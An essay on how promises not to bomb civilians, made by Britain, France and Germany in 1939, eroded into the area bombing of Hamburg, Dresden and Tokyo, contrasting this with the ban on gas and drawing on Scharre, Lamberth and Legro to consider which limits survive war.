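# The collapse of restraint in Second World War city bombing as a lesson for AI weapons norms

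## What did the powers promise in September 1939, and how did the promise fail within a year?

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's industry, cities or morale, away from the battlefield. When the Second World War began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all promised not to bomb civilians. Within a year British and German aircraft were bombing Berlin and London, and by 1945 air raids had burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. Arms control researchers still study the case because the promise shaped military orders for months before it failed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, use it to ask what sort of limit on military AI could survive a war, and conclude that the limit has to be simple and clear. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) compares the British and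 German air forces and instead emphasizes what each believed about how to fight. Both explanations depend on which targets each side bombed and in what order.

### The appeal and the answers

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin D. Roosevelt sent the same message to London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw. The text is preserved in a State Department telegram, Roosevelt (1939), *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. Roosevelt asked every government that might fight to declare publicly that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air. Each government would give this pledge on the understanding that all its opponents kept the same rules. The appeal named no judge or penalty, so its only enforcement was reciprocity, the expectation that an enemy will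 answer a violation in kind.

Britain replied the same day, through its embassy in Washington, that it was already "settled policy" to confine bombardment to strictly military objectives, on Roosevelt's condition (British Embassy, 1939). The French reply reached Washington that afternoon in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1939). France said its commander-in-chief already had orders not to bombard civilian populations, but it reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy did not show the same restraint.

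A joint Anglo-French declaration followed. The British government (1939) notified Washington of it on 3 September, the day both countries went to war, though a New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past's *Air Bombing*, shows that the Foreign Office had issued it by the 2nd. It was the strictest of the public promises, covering naval guns and land artillery as well as aircraft and allowing attacks only on "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". It ended with the same escape clause.

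Sources give different dates for Hitler's reply. In December 1943 a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that it came on 3 September, according to Hansard (1943), the record of British parliamentary debates. That date must be wrong. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, read Hitler's text to the House of Lords soon after the war began, and Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939) gives it in full. In it Hitler refers to "my Reichstag speech of to-day", which he gave on 1 September. A New York dispatch dated 2 September, in Papers Past's *Attitude to Roosevelt*, also carried the reply.

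The *Air Bombing* report lost a word in transmission and had Hitler agreeing that "the bombing of non-military objectives accords with my viewpoint". In the full text, he called it a humanitarian principle to refrain from such bombing and endorsed Roosevelt's request "unconditionally". But his unconditional endorsement was of governments making public declarations, and the restraint itself was conditional, like everyone else's. The German air force had orders to restrict itself to military objectives, and it was a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces do the same. Hitler was blunter in his Reichstag speech. In the translation printed in The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939), he said an enemy who took the order as a licence to fight by other methods would get an answer "that will deprive him of hearing and sight".

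### Open towns and military objectives

Roosevelt had asked the powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. In their replies, they mostly promised to limit bombing to military objectives. The difference was large, because a rail yard among tenements is as much a military objective as a barracks in open country, and a government could bomb it without breaking this promise.

The phrase "unfortified cities" also left a loophole. The 1907 Hague rules forbade attacks on undefended places, but almost any large city had some anti-aircraft guns. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany justified bombing Warsaw on the ground that the city had defences. They judge this technically true but clearly against the spirit of the law, since air defences in 1939 were too weak to protect any city in practice. They add that Germany was bolder because Poland could hardly retaliate. Poland made only one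 air attack on Germany, against a factory at Ohlau.

German bombers were over Warsaw on the day Hitler endorsed the appeal, although low cloud and Polish fighters blunted the raids. On 13 September Hitler's headquarters issued a statement, which the American chargé in Berlin cabled home in Kirk (1939), *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*. The headquarters claimed that German airmen had so far shown "excessive consideration" for open towns and that Polish authorities were calling on townspeople to fight. It said German forces would from now on break resistance in such places with every means they had. On this reading, a town lost its protection as soon as anyone in it resisted.

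Biddle (1939), the American ambassador to Poland, had watched some of the bombing himself. His account in *The Minister in Rumania (Gunther) to the Secretary of State* describes low-flying aircraft over Krzemieniec, a small town to which the foreign embassies had retreated. The aircraft bombed the street in front of the American embassy, dropped incendiaries on the town centre and machine-gunned the market place, killing a woman and a child. Biddle found it hard to explain much of the German bombing as anything but a deliberate attempt to terrorise.

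Roosevelt replied to the Polish president on 18 September with his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939). He said he was "deeply shocked" and hoped the belligerents would renew their orders against bombing civilians, but he announced no consequence if they did not. On 25 September, the Luftwaffe (the German air force) dropped some 560 tons of high explosive and 72 tons of incendiaries on Warsaw while German artillery shelled it, and the garrison offered to surrender the next day. The press put the civilian dead at 20,000 to 40,000, but later estimates are nearer 6,000 or 7,000.

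Historians still argue over how far the bombing of Poland broke the promise. Richard Overy's *The Bombing War*, as Stephenson (2013) describes it in a review, treats the Polish campaign as a model of air forces supporting an army, with raids on power supplies that inevitably killed civilians. Stephenson objects that this depends on whether one accepts a gasworks beside housing as a military target. The bombing of Krzemieniec fits Overy's account badly, since a British minister told the Commons that the town held only the Polish foreign ministry and the diplomats, and no military objective. But one small town can't show what the whole campaign was like, and the German forces would have had good military reasons to attack Warsaw whatever they thought of its inhabitants.

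Britain did not retaliate, and its commanders had much stricter orders than the public promise required. The instructions that the British government passed to Washington on 12 September allowed bombers to attack warships and dockyards, army and air force units and their depots, roads and railways in military use, and military fuel dumps. The list did not include factories. If commanders knew that a legitimate target was somewhere in a populated area but could not locate it precisely, they could not attack it. These rules applied even in retaliation for indiscriminate bombing. But the government was open about the instructions being temporary. It described them as stricter than the law required, and as a policy which it might be "expedient to adopt at the outset of the war".

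Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, also qualified Britain's promise on 14 September. He told the Commons that Britain's restrictions had depended on the enemy observing them too, and that Britain was free to act if the enemy did not. According to Hansard, he added that whatever others did, his government would never attack civilians "for purposes of mere terrorism". That wording did not rule out attacking a city for some other purpose.

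The powers also had no way to establish what had happened in a disputed raid. On 27 September Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member of parliament, proposed sending a neutral commission to the scene of any alleged bombing of civilians to report whether it was deliberate. Both sides would promise not to retaliate before the commission reported, or at all if the killing was an accident. According to Hansard, R. A. Butler replied for the Foreign Office that the difficulties would be "almost insuperable". No such commission existed eleven months later, when a few German crews bombed London by mistake.

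### What airmen and lawyers had expected

Much of the thinking about air power between the wars favoured bombing cities early and hard. The best-known theorist, the Italian Giulio Douhet, argued that attacks on cities would destroy social order until the people rose up and demanded peace. His ideas suited the Royal Air Force (RAF). In the First World War, Germany had sent 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain. The raids killed about 1,400 people, few by the standards of that war, but they frightened Londoners badly, and British airmen concluded that a larger bombing campaign could break a nation's will. Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's chief, held that the "moral effect" of bombing was twenty times the material effect, a figure for which Scharre and Lamberth can find no evidence.

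The politicians were hardly more hopeful. Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", meaning that no defence could protect a city. If he was right, a government could protect its cities only by threatening to bomb the enemy's, and it would obviously be tempted to strike first. Governments that believed this were always going to be nervous about relying on each other's promises of restraint.

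In 1923 lawyers at The Hague drafted rules that banned bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population", but no government ever brought them into force. Away from the front, a crew would have had to abstain if it could not hit a military target without indiscriminately bombing civilians. Near the fighting, an army could have bombed a town if it reasonably presumed that the military concentration there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Whether a street was protected would therefore have depended on how far away the armies were and how a commander weighed the target.

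In 1938 the League of Nations Assembly adopted a resolution with three principles: intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, targets had to be legitimate and identifiable military objectives, and attackers must not hit nearby civilians through negligence. In March 1939 a member of parliament asked Butler when the resolution would become operative. Butler replied, according to Hansard, that practical steps to secure observance were "now under consideration". War came less than six months later. The British instructions of September 1939 repeated the three principles almost word for word, but the principles had little other practical effect.

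### May to September 1940

Restraint between Britain and Germany mostly held through the first winter. Hitler forbade air attacks on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. Britain was more willing to bomb German ships but avoided strategic targets on land. On 10 May 1940, Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on its way into France.

On the night of 11–12 May RAF bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, a town in western Germany. Legro counts this as the first strategic raid of the war and thinks it may have been an accident. The British cabinet was still debating daily whether to allow such raids, and the historian H. W. Koch has speculated that Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range force, acted on its own authority. Legro finds the evidence inconclusive. On the night of 14–15 May the RAF attacked Mönchengladbach again, as well as Aachen.

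By then Rotterdam was on fire. Dutch troops held the north bank of the river, and General Rudolf Schmidt, commanding the German forces opposite, had asked for a precision attack by dive-bombers. The Luftwaffe instead sent about ninety Heinkel level bombers. On 14 May Schmidt opened surrender talks and signalled that the strike should be delayed. The air fleet's headquarters had his message about forty minutes before the bombs fell. Red flares were the last way to call off the attack. Most of the 36 aircraft from the south saw them and turned back, but the 54 from the north-east flew on and bombed. About 97 tonnes of bombs fell, mainly on housing and the medieval centre, and the fires merged.

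An official Dutch list published in 2022 counts 711 dead from that raid, out of at least 1,150 people killed in Rotterdam during the invasion. Some 85,000 people lost their homes. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead, about forty times the true figure, and this was the number the British public saw.

On 15 May the British government authorised Bomber Command to attack the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the first raid went out that night. The permitted targets now included oil plants and blast furnaces, the kind of target the September instructions had left out. Scharre and Lamberth write that the bombing of Rotterdam changed British thinking. Overy, in Stephenson's summary, attributes the decision to the desperate fighting on the Western Front, with Winston Churchill, prime minister since 10 May, and the Labour leader Clement Attlee both strongly in favour. Overy's explanation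 fits the dates somewhat better, since the cabinet was already arguing about such raids before Rotterdam was bombed, though the bombing may have made the argument easier to win.

The RAF still had orders to bomb military targets, but it bombed at night and so inaccurately that aiming at oil and rail targets in Hamburg, Cologne or Essen meant bombing the cities around them.

Germany did not retaliate in kind for the first British raids, although Hitler had said in September that his restraint depended on his opponents'. Legro reports that in the whole western campaign German bombers flew strategic missions only over four days in June, against aircraft factories around Paris and fuel dumps at Marseilles. Hitler apparently thought the first British raids were a mistake, made by someone who had panicked under pressure or by an air force acting on its own.

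German night raids on Britain began in June on a small scale. Heinkels attacked several areas on the night of 18–19 June, and in July German aircraft came inland on all but four nights, according to the British Modern Military History Society's *The Rationale behind the Blitz*. German orders still restricted attacks on civilians. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, told his crews to attack industry and air force targets and to avoid unnecessary loss of civilian life. Hitler's Directive 17, issued at the start of August, named the RAF and the aircraft industry as the main targets and reserved to Hitler any decision on "terror attacks as measures of reprisal". In July, Churchill was asking about the means to bomb Berlin. He spoke of answering an attack on London, but he also gave a planning date of 1 September.

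On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries at Rochester and Thameshaven, some twenty miles east of London, overshot their targets and bombed the city instead. They did light damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious at the breach of orders and had the crews sent to the infantry. Their bombs may not have been the first to hit London. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, bombs had been falling in and around the city since mid-August.

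Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about a hundred British bombers set off for Berlin. They struck Tempelhof airfield and the nearby Siemens works, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Blitz of 1940*, and four days later others hit a Berlin railway station. A government could still call all three targets military, but Hitler did not see it that way. In a speech on 4 September he promised to answer every few thousand kilograms of British bombs with hundreds of thousands in a single night, and said of Britain's cities that "we will eradicate" them.

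On 7 September 1940, German bombers attacked the docks of east London in two waves. The raids on British cities that followed, known as the Blitz, lasted until May 1941 and killed about 43,000 people, 28,000 of them in London.

The OUPblog essay, whose case is close to Overy's, argues that the raid of 7 September was already part of Germany's plan, although German propaganda called it an act of vengeance and the order of events makes that easy to believe. Germany meant to land troops on 15 September, and an attack on London was to be the last stage of preparation, disrupting transport and spreading panic. People in western Germany had spent weeks of nights in shelters and were demanding reprisals. The regime had already ordered the raids, so it could call the first of them revenge without changing its plans.

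The invasion timetable is good evidence that London was going to be a target soon. It is weaker evidence about what Hitler would have allowed there without the raids on Berlin, because he had reserved the decision on terror attacks for himself and his anger seems real. Either invasion planning or retaliation could explain the afternoon attack on the docks, so how much the stray bombs of 24 August mattered depends partly on which motive one believes.

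Even then, the Germans still spoke of military targets. According to the essay, Hitler rejected simple terror bombing, and the Luftwaffe thought attacks on residential districts a waste of effort. After the invasion plan lapsed, the Luftwaffe aimed to blockade Britain by bombing ports, warehouses, food and oil stocks, and aero-engine works, which were the target of the raid on Coventry on 14 November. The crews made no effort to avoid killing civilians, and the dock districts had some of the most crowded and worst-sheltered housing in the country.

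An early opinion poll in London found 46 per cent in favour of bombing German civilians and 46 per cent against. In an interview with the historian Laurence Rees (Rees and Overy, *How important is the Blitz in the history of the war?*), Overy argues that by 1941 the British death toll had made the ethical argument redundant for most people. Some still hoped in their letters and diaries that the Germans would not suffer the same. But as long as their government presented the bombing as an attack on Germany's capacity to make war, Overy says, they had no scruples about it.

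## How did burning whole cities become policy between 1942 and 1945?

By the end of the Blitz, British and German bombers had killed tens of thousands of civilians, but both air forces still mostly named docks, factories and railways as their targets. The bigger changes came later, and officials planned most of them well before the bombers could carry them out. In Britain, the change began with a study of photographs.

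### The Butt Report

In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined more than 600 photographs that British night bombers had taken in June and July. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had asked for the study because he doubted the bombing's accuracy. *The Making of Bombing Strategy*, part of the British official history, gives the results. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr. Across all targets, it was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen on moonless nights.

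These figures include only crews who claimed to have attacked, and counting every aircraft sent lowers the proportions by a third. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews Butt counted as successful had probably bombed open country.

Bomber Command's officers objected. One argued that the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Butt admitted that crews had taken nearly half of the photographs before or after bombing. But the errors would have had to be enormous for the earlier belief in accurate bombing to be right, and later evidence also suggested that accuracy was poor. On the night of 1 October, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, reports placed British bombers over 27 other towns.

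After Butt's figures, the government could have moved the bombers to other work, such as hunting submarines, or held them back until crews could navigate properly. Cherwell and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, both concluded that navigation had to improve, but the new equipment was months away, and the Air Staff wanted to keep attacking Germany in the meantime. With the army driven off the Continent, the chiefs of staff had already called bombing the weapon on which Britain "must principally depend". That left area bombing, which targeted whole built-up districts. According to a speaker in the documentary transcript *Area bombing*, cities were the only targets that average crews could reliably find night after night.

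The difficulty of locating a military target in a populated area was now the main argument for bombing the area. Under the first wartime instructions, in September 1939, a commander who could not locate the target had to leave the area alone.

### The arithmetic of Coventry

The Air Staff used German raids on Britain to work out how many bombers it would need. At Coventry in November 1940, the Luftwaffe had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. British analysts had devised an "index of activity" to try to measure lost production from every cause, including workers' fear and fatigue. They estimated that Coventry's index fell by 63 per cent the morning after the raid and took 35 days to recover. They supposed that four or five such raids in a row would bring the index to zero, and that after a sixth the town would never recover.

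The planners then chose 43 German towns with a combined population of about 15 million. Attacking each town once a month at Coventry's rate would take 18,750 tons of bombs. They assumed only a quarter of the aircraft would find their targets, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. If each aircraft carried three tons and each squadron flew a hundred sorties a month, that required 250 squadrons of sixteen aircraft, or 4,000 heavy bombers. In September 1941 Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

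The calculation depended on a guess about what happens to a town after a second or third raid, which nobody had measured. Churchill did not believe the forecast. He replied that bombing's effects had been "greatly exaggerated" and that German raids had, if anything, strengthened British morale. Portal answered that Britain had already built its strategy and factory programme around the bomber, and that if Churchill no longer believed in it, he would need another plan at once. Churchill partly backed down. He kept the production programme but warned Portal against expressing confidence in bombing "in terms of arithmetic". He objected to the forecast, and neither man raised the promise of 1939 in this exchange.

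### The directive of 14 February 1942

After heavy losses in November 1941, the government ordered Bomber Command to conserve its strength. By the time the Air Staff wanted to resume, the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war, and bombing was no longer Britain's only way of attacking Germany. On 9 February 1942 Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, argued to his colleagues that the season suited incendiary attacks, that heavy raids would encourage the Russians, and that the raids would depress German morale further if they coincided with Russian victories. He could also offer a new radio navigation aid called Gee, which would probably work for only a few months before the Germans countered it.

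The Air Ministry sent Bomber Command its new directive five days later. The "primary object" of operations was now the morale of the enemy's civilians, particularly industrial workers. Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne, all within Gee's range, headed the list of targets. The directive authorised the commander to use his force "without restriction", which lifted the order to conserve aircraft but did not end all limits. Portal stated the change most clearly in a pencilled note the next day. Because an appendix had mentioned each town's industries, he wanted it understood that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories".

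This large decision had little formal approval. The Defence Committee, the ministers who oversaw military policy, had accepted area bombing in principle in 1941, and Churchill agreed to resume the offensive. But the committee never ruled on Sinclair's paper, because the chiefs of staff could not agree on what to recommend. In mid-March the vice-chiefs still had no official knowledge of the directive's contents.

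Arthur Harris, whose name became attached to the policy, took over Bomber Command on 22 February, eight days after the directive. Peter Gray, in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, calls it a serious misconception that area bombing began with him. Gray, a retired air commodore writing in the RAF's journal, is defending his old service, but the dates support his claim. The RAF had deliberately attacked the centre of Mannheim in December 1940, in reply to Coventry, and the Coventry calculations were made in autumn 1941.

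### Harris chooses towns that burn

Harris had considerable freedom in choosing which towns to attack. His first raids on Essen achieved little, and he wanted an easy success to show doubters in Parliament and the other services. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, he chose Lübeck because it was easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses. On 28–29 March 1942 he sent 234 aircraft carrying roughly equal weights of incendiaries and high explosive. They destroyed 1,425 buildings, most of them homes, and killed 312 people.

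Rostock, another old Baltic port, was next, on four nights in April. The raids destroyed 70 per cent of the old town. Some crews had separate orders to hit the Heinkel aircraft works, and they eventually did, but the factory was back at full production within three days. Germany answered with raids on historic English towns that killed more than 1,600 people.

That spring Cherwell gave the policy another justification, arguing that "dehousing" German workers was worthwhile even if the bombs missed the factories. But British evidence already suggested otherwise. The Government of Canada's historians report that air raids on Hull and Birmingham had reduced production by no more than 5 per cent, and that a researcher withdrew an earlier claim that morale in Bristol was more vulnerable than the city's factories. Portal and Harris preferred reports from prisoners and neutral newspapers that German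 morale was under strain. At the end of May Harris sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne in a single night. The raid won over much of the public and gave the campaign political protection.

In January 1943 British and American leaders adopted a joint directive at Casablanca. It called for the progressive destruction of Germany's military, industrial and economic system and "the undermining of the morale of the German ...", as quoted in the RAF history *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*. Harris could read this as support for what he was already doing, and the American air force as support for attacking factories.

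### Hamburg

A firestorm is a mass fire that draws in air strongly enough to create its own winds and consume a district. The one at Hamburg in July 1943 depended on getting many bombers over a small area in a short time, and German radar made this harder. The Germans had divided the approaches to their country into boxes. In each box, a controller used radar to track a bomber and guide a night fighter towards it, but could handle only one interception at a time.

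The British defeated the system with "Window", strips of metal-coated paper that crews dropped in bundles. Each bundle produced an echo much like a bomber's, so the radar screens filled with false echoes. Britain had held the device back for more than a year because it feared Germany would copy it. On its first night of use, 24–25 July, nearly 800 bombers attacked Hamburg and only twelve failed to return.

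The firestorm came three nights later, when more than 700 aircraft dropped about 2,300 tons of bombs. High explosive broke roofs and windows, blocked streets with rubble and kept firefighters under cover. Incendiaries then set fire to the exposed interiors. This was the usual British mixture, but the weather made it far more destructive. The evening temperature was about 30 degrees Celsius, the air was unusually dry, and little rain had fallen. Most of the city's fire engines were also on the far side of town, damping down fires from the first raid. In the crowded working-class districts of Hammerbrook and Hamm, separate fires joined into one within about half an hour. Many people who stayed in their cellars died of heat or carbon monoxide poisoning.

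The whole series of raids, which ended on 3 August, killed an estimated 34,000 to 43,000 people, most of them on that one night. About 900,000 people fled the city. The planners had wanted to destroy the city, but the destruction depended partly on weather they could not control, and Bomber Command failed to produce anything comparable in a long winter of raids on Berlin.

### Dresden and its controversy

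In January 1945 the Soviet army was advancing quickly into eastern Germany, and British planners looked for ways to help it. Churchill pressed Sinclair for attacks on Berlin and other large eastern cities. The Air Ministry then told Harris to bomb Berlin, Dresden, Leipzig and Chemnitz to cause confusion in the evacuation from the east and hamper troop movements from the west. At the Yalta conference in early February, Soviet commanders asked for strikes on German communications. Dresden was a major rail junction and had factories making optical and electrical equipment for the armed forces. But in its briefing note, the RAF also described refugees crowding into the city and said the raid would show the Russians what Bomber Command could do.

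Nearly 800 British bombers attacked Dresden in two waves on the night of 13–14 February 1945 and started a firestorm in the old town. American bombers, assigned to hit the rail yards, followed by day on the 14th and 15th. German propaganda soon put the dead at 200,000 or more, and David Irving's 1963 book on the raid popularised a figure of 135,000. In 2004 the city appointed a commission of historians, which compared burial, registry and other records and searched for evidence of unrecorded victims. It concluded in 2010 that up to 25,000 people had died.

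On 28 March 1945 Churchill sent the chiefs of staff a minute saying it was time to review the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He said the destruction of Dresden raised serious questions about Allied bombing. Portal objected, and Churchill replaced the minute with a milder one that did not mention terror or Dresden. In it he argued that the Allies would need somewhere to live when they occupied Germany.

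The best evidence for critics of the Dresden raid is where the British crews aimed. The railway was a legitimate target, but the British bombers marked and burned the old town, and trains were running through the city again within days. A. C. Grayling's *Among the Dead Cities* argues that area bombing in general was neither necessary nor proportionate, and Donald Bloxham has written about Dresden as a war crime.

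Defenders of the bombing point out that nobody in February 1945 knew the war in Europe would end in May. German rockets were still hitting London and Antwerp, Soviet soldiers were dying in huge numbers, and prisoners were dying in the concentration camps. Defenders argue that wrecking a transport centre might have saved more people than it killed if it shortened the war by even a few days. Gray, discussing the bombing offensive as a whole, notes that no government had ratified the 1923 Hague rules on air warfare, and he thinks it wrong to judge wartime commanders by later moral theories. He also insists that the Air Ministry took the law seriously and that its officials kept worrying about how the campaign looked.

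Gray is right about the law, but that doesn't answer the moral objection. Churchill himself used the word "terror" within six weeks of the raid, so the objection did not come only from later theorists. The defence also depends on the attack having helped the Soviet advance in a way that a raid on the rail yards could not have, which is hard to show because the trains were soon running again.

### The American change

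American air commanders had started from the opposite doctrine, precision bombing, which meant aiming at a particular target such as a factory or rail yard. They planned to do this by day from heavily armed formations. But German fighters shot down so many unescorted bombers that the formations could not regularly attack distant targets without protection. Cloud also hid many targets. In the last twenty months of the European war, crews aimed about half of the American bombs without seeing the target, mostly by radar, which was so inaccurate that aiming at a rail yard in a city was not very different from aiming at the city. The American postwar survey of the bombing found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

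Results over Japan were worse. By early March 1945 the B-29, the new long-range bomber, had attacked one aircraft engine plant near Tokyo eight times without success. *Urban Area Attacks*, a chapter of the American official history, reports that after 19 January no mission had clear weather over its target, and that at best 17 per cent of the bombs landed within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. *American Heritage* attributes the poor results to cloud and the jet stream, the very strong high-altitude wind over Japan. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, had already replaced the commander, Haywood Hansell, a firm believer in precision bombing, with Curtis LeMay.

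But planning for fire raids began long before these failures. Air staff officers began serious work on Japanese targets in March 1943, and the army tested incendiaries on model houses at Eglin Field in Florida and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Army engineers also mapped the most flammable parts of Tokyo, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Deadliest Air Raid in History*. In October 1943 an intelligence study estimated that 1,700 tons of small oil-filled bombs, if they all landed on target, could burn out the industrial areas of Japan's twenty leading cities. Planners expected that burning the six largest cities would kill more than half a million people.

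The main disagreement was over timing. A committee of analysts advising Arnold wanted to wait until the air force could burn several cities in quick succession, before Japan could adapt. Some of Arnold's staff thought this too cautious. In June 1944 one committee member correctly guessed that enough bombers would be ready by March 1945. On 19 February 1945 Arnold's headquarters raised fire attacks on cities to second priority, behind attacks on aircraft engine plants.

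LeMay therefore inherited the idea of burning Japanese cities, but he changed how the bombers flew. Earlier fire raids had flown at high altitude, where the wind scattered the bombs. He ordered his crews down to between about 5,000 and 9,000 feet, which improved their aim, strained the engines less and let them carry more bombs. He also moved the attack to night, when the cloud usually thinned and Japan had few effective fighters. Crews would bomb one by one because they could not hold formation in the dark. Leaving the guns' ammunition behind saved another 3,200 pounds per aircraft, and the average bomb load rose to about six tons. Some of his own anti-aircraft experts thought the low approach was suicidal. Arnold learned of the plan only the day before the raid.

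### Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945

According to *Urban Area Attacks*, 334 B-29s took off with about 2,000 tons of bombs. Sams (2015), in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*, counts 279 that reached Tokyo and dropped 1,665 tons. The target was a rectangle of about four miles by three, with about 103,000 people per square mile and houses mostly of wood, bamboo and plaster. The first aircraft marked it with large napalm bombs that started fires too big for hand pumps. The others scattered clusters of six-pound incendiaries around those fires, and a strong wind did much to spread the flames.

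Tokyo had 8,100 trained firemen, but their chief later said the fires were out of control within thirty minutes. People fled to the canals, and in some of the smaller ones the water boiled. The fire burned out 15.8 square miles and destroyed 267,171 buildings, about a quarter of the city's total, leaving a million people homeless. The Americans lost fourteen bombers. The official count of the dead was 83,793, and clearing the bodies took twenty-five days. Sams puts the toll above 100,000, and most historians estimate 90,000 to 100,000. A precise figure is probably impossible, because whole neighbourhoods died and the fire destroyed their records. Most estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki are too high to support LeMay's later claim, quoted in American Heritage, that "we scorched and boiled and baked to death more people" in Tokyo than died in both atomic bombings.

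LeMay's crews burned Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe over the next nine days, then Nagoya again. They stopped because they had run out of incendiaries.

Historians disagree about whether the firebombing of Tokyo broke with earlier American practice. Mark Selden sees it as the start of an American way of war that makes whole populations the target. Evangelista (2016) argues in *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* that throughout the war the United States treated the population centres around military targets as if they were the military objectives. He points out that Allied bombers attacking railways carried the largest bombs they could lift and added incendiaries to ensure damage.

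Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025) fits between these views. According to Penguin's summary, the book is about how the willingness to kill civilians "became normalized" as the war went on. A review in the Asian Review of Books explains the reasoning that made this possible. An army depends on factories and factories depend on workers, so the workers could come to seem a military target too. The review also contrasts Britain's embrace of area bombing in Europe with a more hesitant American approach.

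The evidence on planning favors the continuity view, since American officers had been studying how to burn Japanese cities for two years and knew roughly how many people it would kill. But the orders changed. When commanders sent a crew to bomb a German rail yard through cloud, they knew it might well hit houses, but the stated target was still the yard, whereas at Tokyo it was the district. The orders gave the many small workshops among the houses as the main reason for the attack, and the disruption that civilian casualties would cause at larger plants as another.

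Japan, whose bombers had burned much of Chongqing earlier in the war, could not retaliate with similar raids because it had no bomber that could reach American cities and return. Instead, it released thousands of balloons carrying small bombs across the Pacific. They killed six people, a woman and five children at a picnic in Oregon in May 1945. Franklin Roosevelt, who had asked the European powers in 1939 never to bomb civilians from the air, was still president when the B-29s firebombed Tokyo. He did not stop the fire raids before his death a month later.

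## Why did the limits on bombing fail when the ban on gas held?

Britain, Germany and the United States each stored tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas while their bombers burned cities. The Soviet Union also held tens of thousands of tons. Douhet had recommended dropping gas and explosives on cities together, but none of the four countries did so at any point in the war, and none made serious use of gas on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth list only a few isolated incidents in Poland, which may have been accidents, and small-scale use by Japan against China, which had no gas of its own.

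Treaties don't explain the difference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but an 1899 declaration had already banned gas shells, and the armies of the First World War used gas anyway. German troops released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in April 1915, and Germany then argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Many governments also ratified the 1925 protocol on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas, so it depended on reciprocity, as the 1939 promises on bombing did.

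### Scharre and the clear line

Scharre's explanation uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. Enemies who can't negotiate may still settle on the same limit if one possibility stands out so plainly that each expects the other to choose it. For example, an army that wants to show it will advance only so far might stop at a river rather than in the middle of a field, because its opponent will recognise the river as a stopping place.

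Schelling thought "no gas" worked this way. The powers could have adopted other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, or no gas without warning. Some of these might have made sense, but neither side could have guessed which one the other would pick. Schelling wrote that "some gas" "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances", which "no gas" avoided.

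Scharre and Lamberth argue that the limits on bombing were a matter of degree. Air forces were already using bombers against ships, and then against military targets on land, with each extension a small step from the one before. A government that allowed those attacks but forbade attacks on civilians had to decide how close to houses a target could be, and how many stray bombs amounted to a violation. Governments could keep gas in depots under central control, but a bomber crew over a dark city had to judge for itself where to drop its load. After some crews misjudged this on 24 August 1940, each side believed it was retaliating for what the other had done. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the end of restraint to "accident, miscalculation, and emotion" rather than to a sudden decision by either government that bombing cities was in its interest.

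Scharre made a shorter version of this argument in a 2018 book, which described the stray bombs on London and Hitler's orders to avoid cities but did not discuss Roosevelt's appeal. He and Lamberth later quoted the appeal at length. It complicates the comparison with Schelling's enemies, who have to guess, because in 1939 the powers had a public text and exchanged written replies. They still ended up with a limit that each could interpret for itself.

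The ban on gas may also have been clear partly because the armed services had little desire for gas. A complete ban on aircraft would have been just as clear, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that it might have had a better chance. But no major power in 1939 was going to give up aircraft, because its army and navy depended on them.

Some of the limits on bombing were clear. For the first eight months of the war, Britain attacked German ships but not strategic targets on land, and the difference between a warship and an inland oil plant is about as clear as Schelling's river. The British government crossed that line on 15 May 1940, after days of cabinet debate.

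### Legro and the beliefs of the services

Legro notes that accidents happened in every kind of warfare the powers had tried to limit, but only some led to escalation. He attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight a war. Officers who believed in a weapon had plans and equipment ready, and they tended to treat an enemy's mistake as a reason to use them. Those who disliked a weapon accepted that such incidents were accidental and tried to keep them quiet.

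*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) applies the argument not only to accidents but also to government preferences, claiming that these beliefs determined which limits governments wanted to keep. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 1996) presents the war as an especially hard test of this argument, because most scholars would expect governments fighting for survival to care about material advantage rather than the customs of their armed services.

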